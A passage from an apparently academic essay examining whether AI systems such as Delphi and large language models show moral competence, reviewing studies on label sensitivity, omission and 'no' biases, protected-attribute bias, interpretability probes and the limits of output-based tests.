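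Talat and colleagues think this defence fails because to output a moral judgement is already to say how things ought to be. That seems too sweeping, since a pollster who reports that most Americans think an act is rude has not called it rude herself. But Delphi's output is "it's rude", with no mention of Americans. How people use the output also matters, because a prediction about what people would say can then determine what a system does. The 2025 paper describes using Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and to steer programs away from harmful actions in a text-based game.

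The defence also weakens the case that Delphi responds to moral reasons. If Delphi only predicts what people would say, it is like Levy's anthropologist, who can report a society's taboos without sharing them.

Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, mix moral judgements with judgements about manners and prudence, which makes it harder still to tell what Delphi has learned. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, because some psychologists deny any coherent distinction between these and moral rules. Even so, the reason not to drink the milk differs from the reason not to help a friend spread lies, and giving the same verdict on both does not show that Delphi can tell the reasons apart.

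Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi lacks agency, so nobody can hold it responsible. The crowdworkers are agents, but they do not control what Delphi does with their judgements or even know about it, so no particular person is responsible for its verdicts. This is right about Delphi, which only prints a few words when someone types in a situation. The objection is weaker against newer systems that carry out tasks. They may be agents in the undemanding sense that covers robot vacuum cleaners, but it does not follow that they are responsible for anything.

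### Moral performance and moral competence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn from human writing and usually from people's ratings of their answers. Many of their moral answers are good. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that studies have found many people prefer AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to a newspaper's ethics column. He doubts this shows that AI has moral expertise.

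*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A competent system's judgement should change when the morally relevant facts change enough to matter, and only then. To test this, we could ask a chatbot whether a doctor should tell a family how a patient died, then vary the question and check whether the answer changes only when it should.

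| Change to the question | Does it matter morally? | What a competent system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had asked her to keep the details private | Yes | Reconsider, and perhaps change its advice |
| The patient died on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No | Give the same advice |
| The options have the labels "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | No | Choose the same option |
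| The question is whether she should hide the truth instead of whether she should tell it | No | Swap "yes" and "no", so that the advice stays the same |

A system with no competence at all can score high on an ordinary test. If a test had 100 questions about whether a doctor may tell a certain lie, and the right answer were always no, a program that always prints "no" would score 100. If the testers instead asked whether she should tell the truth in the same cases, the program would score 0.

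Haas and colleagues want tests that would expose such a program. Language models have probably been trained on most well-known dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so testers need new cases. One example in the proposal involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also repeat each case in different words and formats, and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the season is irrelevant.

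According to the proposal, moral norms also vary between cultures, so we may need a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Better question design cannot solve this problem. The variation complicates the idea of competence, because testers must decide which facts are relevant before they can say whether a system responds to them. They can avoid much of the difficulty by starting with details that nobody thinks relevant, such as the label on an option.

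Most existing tests do not meet these standards. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations mostly test whether models reach the same verdicts as people. Some researchers, including Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *MoReBench*, also assess a model's reasoning. This is an improvement, but a model might write a good explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

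*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken by itself, this definition would include a system that did what the principles require for some unrelated reason. The definition in the *Nature* proposal is closer to responsiveness to reasons, because it concerns what an answer is based on.

### Rewording and irrelevant details

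Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine website to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models tended to favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, broadly as people do, but often had more extreme preferences. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that changing only the labels of the options in such dilemmas, for example from "Case 1" to "(A)", could alter the conclusions about what a model preferred.

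The researchers found that confusion about the new labels partly explained the failures of a small version of Llama 2, which could not consistently follow the instructions. Larger models could in principle handle the format but still failed on the dilemmas. The researchers concluded that these models either did not represent the relevant values properly or could not combine them.

The labels changed the overall conclusions, which suggests that they pushed the answers in a consistent direction. If they had only broken ties at random between nearly equal options, their effects would have tended to cancel out over many dilemmas. People also waver over hard dilemmas, but a consistent shift caused by labels is worse than ordinary wavering, because a label is no moral reason at all for choosing either option.

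The format of the answer can also matter. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* proposal cites a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. People who ask a chatbot for advice about telling a grieving family the truth don't usually give it a list of options, so a good multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to the advice they will get.

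### Biases that people share and biases they do not

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide the most informative comparison with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study compared the models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias in dilemmas that set a rule against the balance of costs and benefits, meaning that they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

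A second study, with 490 participants, found the same omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model they tested except GPT-4o was biased towards answering "no", while people were not. A system with this bias leans towards silence if asked whether the doctor should tell the family the truth, but towards telling them if asked whether she should keep the truth from them, even though her choice is the same.

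These two biases have different implications for the claim that machines merely err as people do. People also tend to prefer inaction, and some philosophers defend this preference because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A model with a stronger preference for inaction may therefore be exaggerating a human tendency. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced a human pattern in which people are less willing to sacrifice someone by pushing him than by diverting a trolley. Gudmunsen could say that such patterns do not lead us to deny that people are moral agents.

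He could not say this about the tendency to answer "no", since people do not have it. It also appears across different dilemmas, so it cannot be a blind spot about one type of moral reason. It is better evidence that something unrelated to morality partly determines the answer. A model with this bias could still respond to strong moral reasons, just as a pair of scales that always reads two grams too high still responds to weight. To find out, researchers would have to see whether the bias disappears when one option is clearly right.

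Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models for biases about protected attributes, the characteristics on which discrimination law usually forbids people to base decisions. In 50,400 trials covering four kinds of dilemma, they found significant biases in every model. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the dilemma, and open-source models tended to favour marginalised groups more strongly. The errors were therefore systematic, although the models did not all share one prejudice. Race is not normally a reason to rescue one of two people in equal danger before the other, so a model that regularly treats it as a reason is responding to the wrong fact.

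Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies, and GPT-4o did not share the tendency to answer "no", so language models need not have it. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, tested a later generation, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five classic dilemmas. The models broadly agreed with one another, tended to stress fairness and avoiding harm, and usually defended their choices when challenged.

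This is some evidence of stability, but it does not show whether the earlier biases have gone, because the dilemmas were famous ones and every model received the same wording. Neuman and colleagues say that later work should repeat the prompts and change one relevant feature at a time. A more recent study, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that people had answered. This makes the comparison fair, but the researchers warn that the order and labels of the options may still influence a model, so they ran supplementary tests.

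Testing how models respond to different kinds of challenge would also help. A system that defends its choice against every objection is no more responsive to reasons than one that gives in to all of them. Testers could tell the system about a patient's wishes that it had overlooked and, in a separate trial, only insist that it was wrong. A competent system should be more likely to change its answer in the first case.

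### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. Talat and colleagues mention studies from 2019 to 2021 that looked for moral distinctions in these numbers, and Jiang and colleagues mention one that probed Delphi for knowledge of moral principles. A common method is to give a model many descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts, record the numbers, and test whether a simple program can use only those numbers to tell the two kinds of act apart.

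If the program succeeds, the model contains information about which acts are wrong, but may not use it. A hospital computer can store a patient's weight without using it to calculate a dose. A stronger experiment would alter the numbers that seem to represent wrongness and check whether the model's verdicts change. If they did, this would be evidence that the representation affects the verdicts, which a list of answers cannot provide.

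It would still be unclear what the numbers represent. They might distinguish acts that are wrong from acts that are not, or only acts that people condemn from acts they approve of. These distinctions usually match, so researchers would need to test cases where they differ, such as a cruel practice that most of the writers in the training data accepted. The numbers might also depend on words such as "murder" and "friend", which would explain good results on ordinary sentences and bad ones on a question about genocide and jobs.

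### What tests of outputs leave open

We judge whether other people respond to moral reasons mainly by what they say and do, but there is reason to ask more of a machine. When a child who has never heard of a surprise party works out that this sort of deception is harmless, we can be fairly sure she did not copy the answer. A language model may have read thousands of discussions of the same example, so it could have copied its answer. Testing it on new cases reduces this problem but does not remove it, because Block's look-up machine would handle new cases just as well.

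Failures are often easier to interpret than successes. If relabelling an option changes a model's advice, something other than a moral reason caused that change, whatever explanation the model gave. A model whose advice stays the same may have recognised that the label was irrelevant, or it may have memorised the dilemma.

Outputs are even weaker evidence of responsibility. If a chatbot writes that it accepts the blame for bad advice, the sentence may be copied, like the Moral Decision Machine's apology. Neuman and colleagues point out that there is no settled way to tell whether a model's account of itself describes what happened inside it, rationalises it afterwards, or is role-play. So a chatbot's words alone cannot show that it has taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

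May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. Passing every test in the *Nature* proposal would show only that a system responds to the right considerations. Someone who accepts List's definition of moral agency might think this is most of what moral agency requires. Gudmunsen, who also requires the capacity to be responsible, would still have to ask whether the system's choices were its own. Two systems could differ in this respect even if they gave the same answer to every question.
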